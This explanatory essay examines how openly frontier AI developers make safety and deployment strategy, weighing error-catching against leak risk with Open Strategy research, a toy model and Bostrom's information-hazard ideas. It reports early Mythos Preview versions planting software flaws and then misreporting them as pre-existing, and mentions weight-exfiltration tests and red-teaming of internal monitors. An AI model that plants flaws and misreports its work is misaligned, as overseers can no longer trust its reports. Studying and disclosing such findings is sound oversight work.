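# How openly frontier AI developers make safety and deployment strategy, and what openness costs in information security

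## What an AI developer's strategy covers, and who can see or shape it

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A developer's safety and deployment strategy consists of its choices about what to train, what risks to accept, which safeguards to require, and when (or whether) to let anyone use the result. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the risks of AI depend heavily on these choices. Whether someone can use a model for a cyberattack depends on the safeguards its developer built and tested, and keeping the model under human control depends partly on the developer's willingness to hold it back when something looks wrong.

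People disagree about how many others should see these choices or help make them. A small group that decides in secret may miss a mistake that a colleague or outsider would have caught, while a company that shares its deliberations may give a rival or an attacker the information they need.

Several developers began as research groups that published their work freely. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) described them as idealistic labs whose scientific culture prized openness and collaboration.

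### One model's path

Claude Mythos Preview is a large language model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and declined to release to the general public. Anthropic described much of the model's history in its *System Card* (2026), the kind of long technical report it publishes with each major model.

A developer's earliest strategic choice about a model is whether to start pretraining, the long and costly run in which the model learns from a huge body of text. In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment (the fit between what it does and what its makers intend) and the security around its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Amodei called the delay very substantial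 in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The public learned of the delay after Anthropic had already decided on it.

Anthropic changed its routine for Mythos Preview because signs during training suggested that the model would be very capable. It had previously let employees use a snapshot, a copy saved partway through training, as soon as its interim tests looked acceptable. This time it kept the model out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours, fearing that a misaligned model might act against the company from inside its systems. A small group had access while specialists in alignment, interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) and security ran about a dozen assessments. For instance, they replayed a week of real coding requests from staff and tried to get the model to steal its own weights. They wrote a single recommendation, research leaders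 reviewed it, and wide internal use began on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement.

That step is internal deployment, meaning a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before or instead of public release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term for systems that only the developing organisation can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts any model that carries out "privileged" tasks inside the company, such as AI research or making training data for other models, even if customers can also use it. The wider definition matters because a model doing such tasks can affect later models.

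Outsiders see little of this stage. Stix and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) reports that most legal duties still begin when a company releases a system externally, so the systems hardest to control operate where ordinary oversight is weakest. The law has started to cover internal use. Charnock and colleagues note that California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess the risks of such use and send the state quarterly summaries.

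Through internal use of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found problems that the 24-hour review had missed. It recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions, and adjusted the training in response. Monitoring also revealed rarer behaviours. For example, early versions that were asked to find security flaws in a piece of software occasionally planted a flaw and then reported it as if it had already been there. In a retrospective, the company gave several reasons why the review had missed these problems. The worst behaviours were rare and tended to appear in long working sessions that its automated tests could not imitate well, and the one-day window pushed testers to look for blatant failures. Anthropic also described a tension between limiting access to a few people and testing the model in as many settings as it would meet in real use.

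This is only a small piece of evidence that secrecy leads developers to miss errors. The wider staff contributed varied use of the model under monitoring, rather than more opinions about whether to deploy it. Giving them access revealed the problem, but it also exposed Anthropic to a model whose risks it had underestimated.

When Anthropic was deciding whether to release the model, outside testers, some of them government organisations, examined it for risks that included cyberattacks, loss of control and help with weapons. Anthropic's specialists wrote up the evidence, asked colleagues for comments, and sent it to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decides how a new model affects the company's assessment of catastrophic risk. This procedure is part of Anthropic's safety framework, its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic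 states that its decision to withhold the model from general release did not stem from the framework's requirements. The company did so because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. It offered the model only to organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a stronger model that the company released in two forms on 9 June. Fable 5 went to everyone, with safeguards that pass queries on some topics to a weaker model. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of defenders. Three days later the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either, and Anthropic said this forced it to take both offline for all users until the end of the month, according to ABC News' *Trump administration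 lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Release has become a series of partial and reversible steps. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that by September both OpenAI and Anthropic were giving some models to selected partners first, slowing some releases and pausing some training.

### Seeing, contributing and deciding

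Open Strategy is a field of management research that studies organisations that let people beyond senior management and its close advisers see strategy or help make it. *Defining Open Strategy*, by Seidl, von Krogh and Whittington, distinguishes two kinds of openness: transparency, which is how much information about strategy people get, and inclusion, which is how far they can contribute to it. Both vary by degree, since a company can tell everyone a little or a few people everything, and can hold one consultation or talk frankly with the same people for years.

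Scholars disagree about whether openness requires sharing decision rights, the formal power to approve, block or reverse a decision. Dobusch and colleagues hold that a process without democratic decision-making should not be called open. Seidl and colleagues hold that inclusion may or may not come with decision rights. For AI developers, it helps to treat inclusion and decision rights separately, since a company can ask thousands of employees for their views and still leave the decision to one officer.

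The Mythos documents show how transparency can work even when outsiders have no role in decisions. Anthropic published its policy and its system card. An outsider compared the two and, in *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, accused the company of missing a disclosure that its own rules required. The outsider could do this without an invitation or a vote, but could not compel Anthropic to reply.

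Inclusion can come with very little transparency. An outside tester can receive a model, report on whether it helps with weapons, and never learn how much the report influenced the developer's decision. Seidl and colleagues rightly note that people can seldom contribute unless someone first tells them what the problem is, but the developer can still keep the deliberation that follows and the final decision private.

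The Commerce Department's order is the starkest example of decision rights. The department could stop the two models because it had legal authority, whether or not it could join or see Anthropic's discussions. A director who votes on a one-page summary is in a similar but less extreme position, with the power to decide but little information. Approval is a weak check when the people giving it know little about what they are approving, but companies can deliberately combine decision rights with access to information. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps choose the company's directors, the power to approve the company's choice of outside reviewers for its risk reports, along with a right to regular briefings.

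People often influence a developer's strategy without any formal right to do so. Two days after the launch of Fable 5, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that Anthropic was changing course after criticism that it had quietly downgraded certain requests. The critics' only power over the company was to complain. According to Curi, OpenAI researchers say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers, and their leverage comes from how scarce and expensive they are. A company spokesperson said instead that internal debate is welcome but the pace of the technology drives policy.

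### Who might take part

Executives and the board hold most of the formal power. Safety staff run the tests and write the recommendations, so they usually know the most about a model's faults, but they may or may not be able to stop its deployment. The rest of the staff, a much larger group, use new models daily and have expertise that no safety team has in full. But each additional person who knows a secret could leak it or have it stolen.

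Contracted evaluators are outsiders who see what the company agrees to show them. Their value is clearest in security work. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring as an adversary would and found several new vulnerabilities.

Governments test developers' safeguards and can also order or ask developers to act. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart have received non-public versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards and found ways around them, and the companies used those findings to strengthen the safeguards. In June 2026, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers at the Trump administration's request. A request is less binding than the order Anthropic received, though perhaps not by much in practice.

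The public, which here includes journalists, academics and customers, mostly learns what a company chooses to publish. The main reason to think it has a claim to more information is that it bears much of the risk if the company is wrong.

### What a company has to lose

Whether it is safe to involve any of these groups depends on what they would have to know, because the consequences of a leak vary greatly with the information leaked.

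| Information | What its loss would do |
|---|---|
| Model weights | Whoever copies them has the model, without the developer's outer safeguards |
| Algorithmic secrets (unpublished methods that make models cheaper to train or more capable) | A rival catches up sooner and at less cost |
| Security architecture | An attacker learns what guards the weights and where the guard is thin |
| Dangerous technical findings, such as an unpatched software flaw or a way round a safeguard | A malicious reader gets direct help with an attack or a weapon |
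| Unflattering safety findings | The company loses reputation, customers or a regulator's goodwill |
| Plans and arguments about strategy | Rivals learn the company's timing, and critics learn its reasons |

Almost nobody argues for sharing model weights or working attack methods with a whole workforce, let alone with the public. People mostly disagree about sharing unflattering findings and strategic arguments, which are often embarrassing without being dangerous. For example, the finding that early versions of Mythos Preview planted flaws and misreported them reflects poorly on Anthropic, but it is hard to see how someone who stole that information could use it.

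Charnock and colleagues offer the most useful framework so far for deciding what to disclose. They separate the security, commercial and reputational risks of disclosure, and they distinguish alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards, which catch particular violations. Describing how a company trains its model to behave will generally reveal no specific weakness, but details of a monitoring system might reveal one that human attackers or misaligned models could exploit.

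Many items fall into more than one class. "Our monitor misses this kind of sabotage" is both an unflattering finding and a detail of security architecture. Strategic plans can also be harmful to release, since news that a competitor has begun a large training run, or has moved much of its computing power to automated research, is commercially valuable and could push other companies to speed up. A company can often split an item and release the harmless part. Anyone can now learn that Rein found holes in Anthropic's monitoring without learning how to exploit them. Charnock and colleagues would have companies do this routinely, with summaries for the public and the details for regulators and trusted evaluators. They concede that this does not remove the reputational risk, because a regulator may still dislike the details. They also pass on a warning that pressure to publish could discourage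 companies from examining their own practices closely.

Much therefore depends on who decides what is sensitive. A company that marks a document as sensitive may be protecting the world, its market position or its reputation, and outsiders cannot tell which. Employees can lose their jobs over the label. OpenAI fired three people in October 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Anthropic (2026) shared some of the task by asking reviewers inside and outside the company to comment on the redactions in its risk report on Mythos Preview, but the company still decided what to redact. In September 2026, Amodei conceded the same about its published reports: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

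## Theory: how adding people affects mistakes caught and secrets lost

Management researchers have studied this trade-off in ordinary companies. Richard Whittington, Ludovic Cailluet and Basak Yakis-Douglas gave the term Open Strategy its current meaning in a 2011 article. According to Seidl and colleagues, the three contrasted it with the older views of Alfred Chandler, who wanted top managers to keep strategy-making to themselves for objectivity and control, and Jay Barney, who preferred secrecy because competitors imitate what they can see. Whittington and his co-authors also noted that companies are more often open about a strategy they have settled than about one they are still working out.

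Involving more people should improve decisions mainly because no leader knows everything relevant. Top managers may understand the whole business, but employees and outsiders far from the centre know much of the detail those managers need. Newcomers may also challenge what management scholars call a dominant logic, the settled picture of the business that leads managers to filter out unfamiliar information. Middle managers who helped make a strategy should carry it out better, though Seidl and colleagues say that empirical research on this is still lacking. People may also accept a decision more readily if they took part in it, even if they didn't improve it.

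### Five dilemmas

*Open Strategy* (Hautz, Seidl and Whittington, 2017) identifies five dilemmas that companies face as they open up: process, commitment, disclosure, empowerment and escalation. *The Benefits and Challenges of Open Strategizing in the Dutch Water Infrastructure* (Slebus, 2024) explains how each arises. The theory comes from other industries, but AI developers face all five dilemmas.

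The dilemma of process is that wider participation brings in knowledge a small group lacks but makes decisions slower and harder to control. *A Dialogic Perspective on Open Strategy* (2019) gives the example of Wikimedia, the movement behind Wikipedia, where discussion with few limits led to conflict and let people pursue personal agendas. Anthropic faced the same choice with Mythos Preview. A small group reviewed the model in 24 hours and produced a single recommendation, but the group missed faults that emerged once the wider staff used the model. A review with hundreds of participants might have found some of those faults, but it would very likely have taken more than a day.

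People who contribute to a strategy also tend to work harder for it, but those whose contributions come to nothing may end up less willing to help than if nobody had asked them. For example, when OpenAI changed its stance on regulation, a spokesperson attributed the change to the pace of the technology. The company's researchers would probably be more willing to speak up again if they believed they had caused the change than if they believed the spokesperson.

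In the dilemma of disclosure, a company that explains its strategy gains legitimacy and narrows the gap between what it knows and what its shareholders know, but it also informs its competitors. More information can even reduce understanding, because audiences interpret it differently or have too much to absorb. When Amodei announced the delay to Anthropic's next pretraining run, he gave the public some evidence that the company would slow down for safety, but he also gave rivals a rough idea of how long they had to catch up.

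Giving people influence also gives them a share of the blame and extra work. If Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust approves an outside reviewer who misses a serious danger, the trustees will be partly responsible for the failure. Employees who take part in strategy usually do so on top of their ordinary jobs.

Escalation means that openness about one thing leads people to expect openness about others. Contributors expect to see more information, their colleagues expect to be included, and people who join discussions come to expect a say in the decision. This gives cautious companies a reason to publish less. If Anthropic had published neither its safety policy nor its system card for Mythos Preview, for example, it would not have faced the complaint about a missing disclosure.

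Hautz and colleagues recognize that companies can retreat from openness, but Haefliger (2019), in *Orientations of Open Strategy*, argues that some kinds of openness are easier to withdraw than others. Managers can stop sharing information at any time so long as they still control the strategy, but once they routinely involve outsiders in making it, they may find it hard to stop. A developer unsure how open it can be therefore has some reason to start by publishing more, and to promise people a role in decisions only when it expects to keep the promise.

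### A simple model

A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate part of this trade-off. Suppose a company shows a strategic plan to n readers. The plan contains a serious flaw with probability f, and catching the flaw in time is worth V, assuming the company acts on the warning. If there is a flaw, each reader independently spots it with probability q. Each reader also leaks the plan with probability p. If anyone leaks it, the loss is L, however many readers do so, because the company can lose the secret only once.

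The chance that every reader misses the flaw is (1 − q)^n, so the chance that at least one catches it is 1 − (1 − q)^n. The same reasoning gives the chance of a leak. The net benefit of showing the plan to n people is therefore:

B(n) = fV[1 − (1 − q)^n] − L[1 − (1 − p)^n]

One more reader helps only if the first n have all missed the flaw and the newcomer spots it, which adds fVq(1 − q)^n to the expected benefit. The newcomer does harm only if nobody has leaked yet and the newcomer does, which adds Lp(1 − p)^n to the expected loss. The company should add a person as long as:

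fVq(1 − q)^n > Lp(1 − p)^n

If each reader is more likely to spot the flaw than to leak (q > p), the left side shrinks faster than the right as the group grows, so once adding another person isn't worthwhile, adding more won't be either. If the first reader is worth adding, the best group size is ln(fVq/Lp) divided by ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)], rounded up to a whole number.

In one example, fV = 10, q = 0.05, L = 50 and p = 0.001. The harm from a leak is five times the expected value of catching the flaw, but a reader is fifty times as likely to spot the flaw as to leak the plan. The formula gives 45.8, so the company should show the plan to 46 people. It could then reduce the chance that each reader leaks by vetting them, which halves p in this example, or reduce the harm from a leak by removing technical detail from the plan, which cuts L to 5.

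| Case | Best n | Chance of catching the flaw | Chance of a leak | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 46 | 91% | 4.5% | 6.8 |
| Vetting halves p | 59 | 95% | 2.9% | 8.1 |
| Redaction cuts L to 5 | 92 | 99% | 8.8% | 9.5 |

The company accepts a higher chance of a leak with redaction because a leak then does much less harm. Without either measure, the benefit falls with each reader after the 46th, and beyond 223 readers the company would do better to show the plan to nobody.

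Redaction does better in this example mostly because it cuts L by a factor of ten, while vetting only halves p. When p is small, the best n depends roughly on p times L, so cutting either by the same factor has about the same effect. Halving L instead of p would give a best n of 60, and vetting good enough to cut p by a factor of ten would give 90. The case for redaction is that a tenfold cut is more plausible for L than for p. Deleting a few pages of technical detail may remove most of the harm a leak could do, but it is hard to find people more reliable than those who already have a 99.9% chance of keeping the secret, and no background check can reliably detect someone who will change their mind next year.

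Readers may need the redacted detail to find the flaw, which the table does not account for. Seidl and colleagues describe companies that post technical problems to a crowd of outsiders but withhold information about the core technology, and then receive solutions that do not fit. Suppose that redaction also halves q, to 0.025. With the original 46 readers, the net benefit would be 6.7, slightly lower than without redaction. If the company used the added safety to show the plan to 161 people, the benefit would rise to 9.1. Redaction therefore works best when a company uses it to show the plan to more people. But if the flaw is in the deleted pages, q is zero and no number of readers will find it, so someone outside the team that wrote the plan still has to read the full version.

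### What the model leaves out

The formula treats each reader as an independent chance to spot the flaw, but colleagues with the same training and the same hopes for a launch are likely to miss the same things. If the 46 readers think so alike that they catch only what five independent readers would, the expected gain from their review falls from 9.06 to 2.26. The expected loss from leaks stays at 2.25, because people who think alike can still leak separately, so there is almost no net benefit. A company should therefore choose a next reader who differs from the previous ones, and one suitable outsider could help more than another dozen members of the same team.

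A larger audience can also make people less candid, especially if they expect someone to leak what they say. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) cites a study of the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee which found evidence that publishing detailed transcripts had stifled dissent. In the model, q falls as n rises. For example, 20 people who speak freely, each with a 5% chance of catching the flaw, will together catch it 64% of the time, while 46 guarded people with a 2% chance each will catch it 61% of the time, with more than twice the risk of a leak. A company can avoid some of this loss of candor by publishing its decision and reasons without saying who made which argument.

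Spies look for whoever is most careless, indebted or resentful, so the most vulnerable reader may matter more than the average one. Replacing one of the 46 readers with someone who has a 10% chance of giving up the plan would reduce the net benefit by about 4.7, or more than two-thirds. This strengthens the case for vetting, provided that it identifies the few people at serious risk, and for redaction, since a spy has less reason to pursue a document without technical secrets. Bostrom adds that knowledge can make its holder a target, so a company exposes its readers to some danger by giving them a secret.

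The model's largest omission may be legitimacy, meaning whether people accept the decision. Catching flaws has diminishing returns, because the fiftieth reader is unlikely to see what the first 49 missed. Acceptance may not diminish this way, since each additional person who gets a fair hearing may support the decision. In the model's units, each additional reader adds at most 0.05 to the expected loss from leaks. If each also added 0.05 worth of acceptance, one two-hundredth of fV, the company should include everyone. But consultation can also reduce legitimacy. Seidl and colleagues warn that people may see it as an attempt by managers to co-opt them, in which case consulting more people would annoy more of them.

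### What a leaked strategy can reveal

The loss from a leak varies greatly with the kind of information, so a single number can't represent it well. Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He classifies these hazards partly by the form the information takes, which affects how much redaction can reduce the risk.

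A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A developer's strategy document might similarly include an appendix with a working attack on the developer's own safeguards. Deleting the appendix would remove most of the danger. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that lets a capable reader work out the details. Sometimes the reader only needs to learn that something is possible. For example, rivals could learn from Anthropic's explanation for withholding Mythos Preview that a language model could find and exploit software flaws, even though the explanation disclosed no specific flaws.

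Attention hazards are the hardest to redact. An attacker has many options, and a document that identifies the most promising ones saves them a long search, even if everything in it is already public. Bostrom observes that the better defenders focus on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions become to an adversary. A list of a developer's five weakest defences would therefore be dangerous even with all the technical detail removed. For documents like this, redaction is unlikely to cut L from 50 to 5. Conspicuous secrecy can also draw attention, since an adversary may infer that whatever a company tries hard to hide is valuable.

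Bostrom also sorts hazards by their effect. Information that strengthens an enemy is an enemy hazard, and information that strengthens a rival is a competitiveness hazard even if the rival means no harm. An embarrassment hazard is a risk of distress or damage to reputation. The same memo can pose all three, so withholding it from an enemy also protects the company from embarrassment, whether or not the company intended that.

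Some of the typology supports openness. Bostrom describes the used-car market, where buyers cannot tell good cars from bad and offer so little that owners of good cars refuse to sell. Similarly, AI developers could get little reward for taking precautions if customers and regulators cannot tell careful companies from careless ones. Releasing more information may be the remedy for this kind of hazard, which Bostrom calls an information asymmetry hazard. He also notes that competitors can copy a firm's processes or organisational structure. The firm loses out if the process is commercially valuable, but the public benefits if rivals copy a good way to review a dangerous model. Bostrom does not try to measure how common or serious any of these hazards are, so a company can use his typology to sort its documents but not to decide how much to release.

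### When one person can disclose alone

Some people leak on purpose because they believe the world should know. The simple model leaves this out because it treats a leak as a chance event with a small probability. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed why leaking on purpose can go wrong even if everyone involved is honest and cares only about the common good.

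Suppose that several people hold a secret and any one of them can release it. Each independently estimates whether release would do more good than harm, and each estimate contains some error. The secret comes out if even one person thinks it should, so the most optimistic person decides for everyone. "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" calls this the unilateralist's curse. One of its examples is *The Progressive*, an American magazine whose staff pieced together how the hydrogen bomb works and published it in the late 1970s. Only four governments are thought to have known the mechanism, and each had kept it secret. The staff believed that secrecy let a security elite set nuclear policy without public scrutiny, and that ending it was worth the risk of helping other countries build the bomb.

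In the model, each person's estimate equals the true value of release plus a random error, normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 1. If release is harmful, with a true value of −1, one person acting alone mistakenly releases the secret 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person releases it rises to about 50% with four people and 97% with twenty. Nobody in the model is selfish, so hiring only well-meaning staff does not solve the problem.

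Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people who could each act alone become less willing to do so. One way to follow it is to ask how good the idea is likely to be if everyone else who could have acted has decided against it. In one version of their model, two people who could each disclose should do so only if they estimate the value at more than 0.54. With four people, the threshold rises to 1. An employee thinking of leaking could likewise ask why colleagues with the same facts have stayed silent. But if they are silent because they fear for their jobs, their silence is weak evidence that the leak would be harmful.

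But a small group that controls disclosure can suppress a true warning. Bostrom and colleagues discuss the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, in which any member of a group can block an action, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can, so the most pessimistic member decides. The table uses their assumptions to compare rules for releasing the same information. It gives the chance of each kind of error when release would be harmful (a true value of −1) or useful (+1).

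| Rule for release | Harmful information gets out | Useful warning stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 16% | 16% |
| Any one of five can release it | 58% | 0.01% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 58% |
| A majority of five decides | 3% | 3% |

No single disclosure rule suits every kind of information. Requiring several people to agree before release makes sense for working attack methods, which are rarely useful to the public and could do great harm. For a warning that a company is about to deploy an unsafe model, it is safer to let any one of several people raise the alarm, ideally with someone who can judge the warning before it becomes public. Majority voting does well at both catching mistakes and keeping secrets, but only if the voters' errors are independent. Executives who would all be embarrassed by the same disclosure may all underestimate its value, and voting will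 not correct this shared bias.

Bostrom also notes in his earlier paper that restrictions on information have often served special interests. He quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that access to secrets gives insiders status and power, and so a reason to see publication as dangerous. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* goes further and defends unilateral action in general, noting that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not clearly support their principle. The arithmetic of the curse is sound, but it cannot show whether a given secret should come out. That depends on what the secret contains, and the people best placed to know often have the most to lose from its release.

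### What it costs to keep a secret

Secrecy can help firms avoid losses, but it also burdens them, as Julia Liebeskind emphasised in *Keeping Organizational Secrets* (1997). Bostrom lists some of the methods firms use, including confidentiality agreements, physical security, pay schemes that discourage staff from leaving, and making things in-house instead of buying them. Some of the resulting expenses appear in the accounts. Other losses are harder to see, such as a better supplier the firm could not use or useful advice a former employee might have given.

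For strategy, the most important hidden drawback comes from need-to-know, the rule that people get only the information their task requires. Applying this rule throughout a company is called compartmentalisation. The rule works well when managers can tell in advance who has something to contribute. But one of the main arguments for Open Strategy is that they often can't, because relevant knowledge is scattered among people whose job titles don't indicate that they have it. Compartmentalisation can also lead two teams to duplicate work or make conflicting plans without either finding out.

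The protection a company gains from secrecy may also be short-lived. Bostrom suggests that secrets might leak faster when the leading military power is further ahead of its rivals, and that it may be impossible to keep more than about one generation of weapons secret. If the same holds for AI, a developer can only delay its rivals, and the value of a secret depends on what the company or the world does with the extra time.

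Vetting can do more harm than good once the simple model includes the staff time, delay and resentment it causes. Suppose that vetting still halves p, but these burdens reduce the net benefit by 0.05 per reader. The best group size then falls from 59 to 38, and the net benefit falls to 5.7, less than the 6.8 that the company would get with 46 readers and no vetting. Redaction also takes work, but only once per document, and in the example it would be worth doing if that work reduced the net benefit by less than about 2.7.

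## Studies and experiments from other organisations

The simple model used invented numbers, and researchers have rarely tried to measure the real ones. Those who study open strategy-making usually count the participants and ask some of them how it went, but seldom record whether participants caught serious mistakes or leaked what they read. Psychologists have measured part of the benefit of openness in experiments where they knew the right answer in advance. US intelligence agencies have made damaging mistakes both by sharing too little and by sharing too much.

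### How many people take part

*Democratizing strategy* (Stieger, Matzler and colleagues, 2012) describes how an Austrian technology company with 370 employees opened a strategy discussion to its staff, and *Crowdsourcing strategy* (Matzler, Füller and colleagues, 2016) retells the case alongside two others. For two weeks, employees could use an internal website to discuss the company's strengths, future products, processes and new technologies, anonymously if they preferred. They started 135 threads, wrote 1,374 comments and raised two technological issues that were new to the company. This is some evidence that a wider group can notice what managers miss, although the case offers no comparison with a strategy that managers wrote alone.

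Larger exercises attracted a smaller share of those eligible to take part. *Rethinking Participation in Strategy and Innovation* (Brielmaier, 2025) gives figures for IBM, which asked all its employees to help write a statement of corporate values. *Closing for the Benefit of Openness* (Dobusch, Dobusch and Müller-Seitz, 2017) follows Wikimedia as it invited the public to help plan its future.

| Organisation | What it opened | Who could take part | Who did |
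|---|---|---|---|
| Austrian technology company | Four strategy questions | 370 employees | 216 registered, about half of them active |
| HypoVereinsbank, a German bank | Standards for customer service | 6,000 or 8,000 employees (the paper gives both figures) | 2,592 |
| German engineering and electronics company | Ideas for new business | One business sector, in a plan that would affect 25,000 employees | 466 |
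| IBM | Corporate values | 350,000 employees | 50,000 looked, under 3% commented |
| Wikimedia | Overall strategy | Anyone | 9,299 registered, 3,096 made at least one edit |

Low participation worsens the trade-off between catching mistakes and keeping secrets, because everyone with access can leak a plan but only those who read it carefully can find its flaws. In the earlier example, showing the plan to 46 people had a net benefit of 6.8. If only 15 of them review it, about the same proportion as took part at Wikimedia, the net benefit falls to 3.1. A developer could avoid some of this loss by giving all staff a summary that would do no harm if leaked and showing the full plan only to people who commit to reviewing it.

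Participants also differ in what they do. Hutter, Nketia and Füller (2017), in *Falling Short with Participation*, distinguished between submitting ideas, commenting on them and evaluating them, and found that the three had different effects. The number of participants is therefore a poor guide to what an exercise achieved. At the Austrian company, the researchers scored participants by how much response their posts got. The top three scored more than 1,000 points each, and about half of the participants scored zero.

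### Why people stay out, and whether taking part wins them over

In an essay in the dissertation, Brielmaier and Martin Friesl explain that turnout is low because the strategy exercise competes for attention with people's ordinary jobs. Employees may not know what they can safely say, so they avoid criticism that would mark them as troublemakers. Senior managers may dislike setting their rank aside, and junior staff may not want to be responsible for the company's strategy. Routine work takes up the day, and many specialists do not think of themselves as strategists.

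Brielmaier and Friesl expect lack of time to matter most online, where people have to fit participation around their work. In a workshop, the company has already set time aside, but people may say little because their boss is in the room. Brielmaier and Friesl based this account on earlier research and did not test it. If they are right, a developer that asks for comments on a deployment plan just before a launch will hear least from the safety staff who are busy testing the model.

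The Strategic Management Society's *Cultivating Inclusion* summarises research by Splitter, Seidl and Whittington, who found that employees took time to learn how to get senior managers' attention, and that specific coaching from those managers helped more than generic advice. This favours a standing group of reviewers, which is also easier to vet, over a single company-wide consultation. But according to the Journal of Management Studies' *How Participation in Strategy Making Undermines Participation*, companies that bring new groups into strategy-making tend to restrict the people who were already involved. A developer would gain little from a staff forum if its executives then listened less to the safety team.

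The evidence that participating in strategy makes employees more committed to it is mixed. Vaara, Rantakari and Holstein, in *Participation Research and Open Strategy*, review several studies of middle managers and other staff. Ketokivi and Castañer found that employees who took part in planning, and then heard the results, were less likely to pursue their own unit's goals at the company's expense. Wooldridge and Floyd found that involving middle managers could improve strategy but did not necessarily make them committed to it. The second result is fairly encouraging for a company worried about dangerous mistakes, since reviewers can find flaws in a plan even if they don't come to support it.

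Participation can also calm people without changing anything. Matzler and colleagues describe a study of a long reorganisation at a large company, where employees used an online forum to share their resentment and support one another. Venting made them less inclined to resist openly. An AI developer whose staff are worried about a real danger would be worse off if a forum relieved the worry and left the danger in place, though managers might count the calm as a success.

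Ortner, Brielmaier and colleagues argue in *How to Create Engaged Transparency Among Employees* that transparency improves strategy only if employees engage with the information they receive. They name four conditions: accessibility, attention, applicability and authenticity. A developer that posts a 200-page risk report on its internal website meets the first condition, but possibly none of the others.

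### Openness with rules

Wikimedia had strong reasons to make its strategy process as open as possible, because volunteers write Wikipedia and their numbers had stopped growing. The process began in August 2009 with a call for proposals on a public wiki and lasted about a year. Participants submitted 842 proposals, but eleven accounts made 42.5% of all edits. Two of these accounts were bots. Another two belonged to full-time facilitators, who together made almost as many edits as the other seven, all volunteers.

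While proposals were still coming in, Wikimedia set up 17 task forces to turn them into recommendations. Anyone could apply, but officials and consultants also approached the people they wanted and decided who joined which group. Of the 107 members, 62 came from the United States or the European Union, and a planned task force on Africa had no members. Officials and consultants condensed the recommendations into five priorities, and the consultants did much of the work on the final plan away from the wiki. Wikimedia published a table tracing the priorities back to the task forces but did not explain how it made the final choices.

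Some disagreements disappeared during the process. Contributors had argued over whether Wikipedia should stay free of commercial influence or let companies buy articles. The finance task force recommended putting more resources into raising donations, which avoided the argument. A summary can also omit a safety warning. If ten specialists comment on a model and one thinks it is dangerous, an executive who reads only a list of common themes may never learn of the objection.

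Dobusch and colleagues conclude that Wikimedia's process needed more rules. Without them, people with time, fluent English and connections at headquarters gained influence informally, and nobody else could challenge how they used it. *Closing for the Benefit of Openness* recommends settling the procedure in advance, including who can take part, which information will stay secret, and when and how the organisation will make each decision. Contributors can then say what they like within those limits. The three researchers interviewed participants and examined the wiki's records, but they studied only one organisation and acknowledge that they could not test whether their remedy works.

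The advice still suits AI developers. A company that states beforehand that it will share test results but withhold attack methods can cite that policy when staff ask for more. Stating the policy beforehand also makes it harder for executives to label a document sensitive because they dislike its conclusions.

In *Opening up*, Mack and Szulanski (2017) compared two large companies that needed an internet strategy in the mid-1990s. HealthCo, a medical company that left many decisions to its divisions, brought 80 employees and other stakeholders together in a workshop. A smaller team, with 15 full-time members drawn from the first group, then chose among the ideas. FoodCo, a food manufacturer that made decisions centrally, gathered information from customers, suppliers and staff through surveys and regular meetings. It gave the problem to an e-commerce team of 20, and senior executives made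 the final choice with that team's leaders.

Mack and Szulanski used interviews with executives to classify what HealthCo and FoodCo each did. At HealthCo, people stayed with their ideas from one stage to the next, and one director asked to join the second team full-time to keep arguing for his. Participants understood how the company was deciding, but they described the process as repetitive and disorganised, and some joined and left within a day. At FoodCo, one set of people supplied ideas and another filtered them, so contributors might never learn what happened to theirs. The researchers did not measure which company ended up with the better strategy.

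AI developers have security reasons to prefer FoodCo's method. A company can survey a thousand employees without showing them the plan, whereas HealthCo's shifting membership would make it hard to track who knew what. But at FoodCo a warning could reach the executives without anyone there to defend it. INSEAD Knowledge's *Strategy Making*, written by the same two researchers, adds that lower-ranking staff may see such involvement as symbolic. A developer could reduce both problems with little effort by letting employees who raise a serious concern check how the summary describes it, and by telling them what the company decided.

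### Whether the strategies were any better

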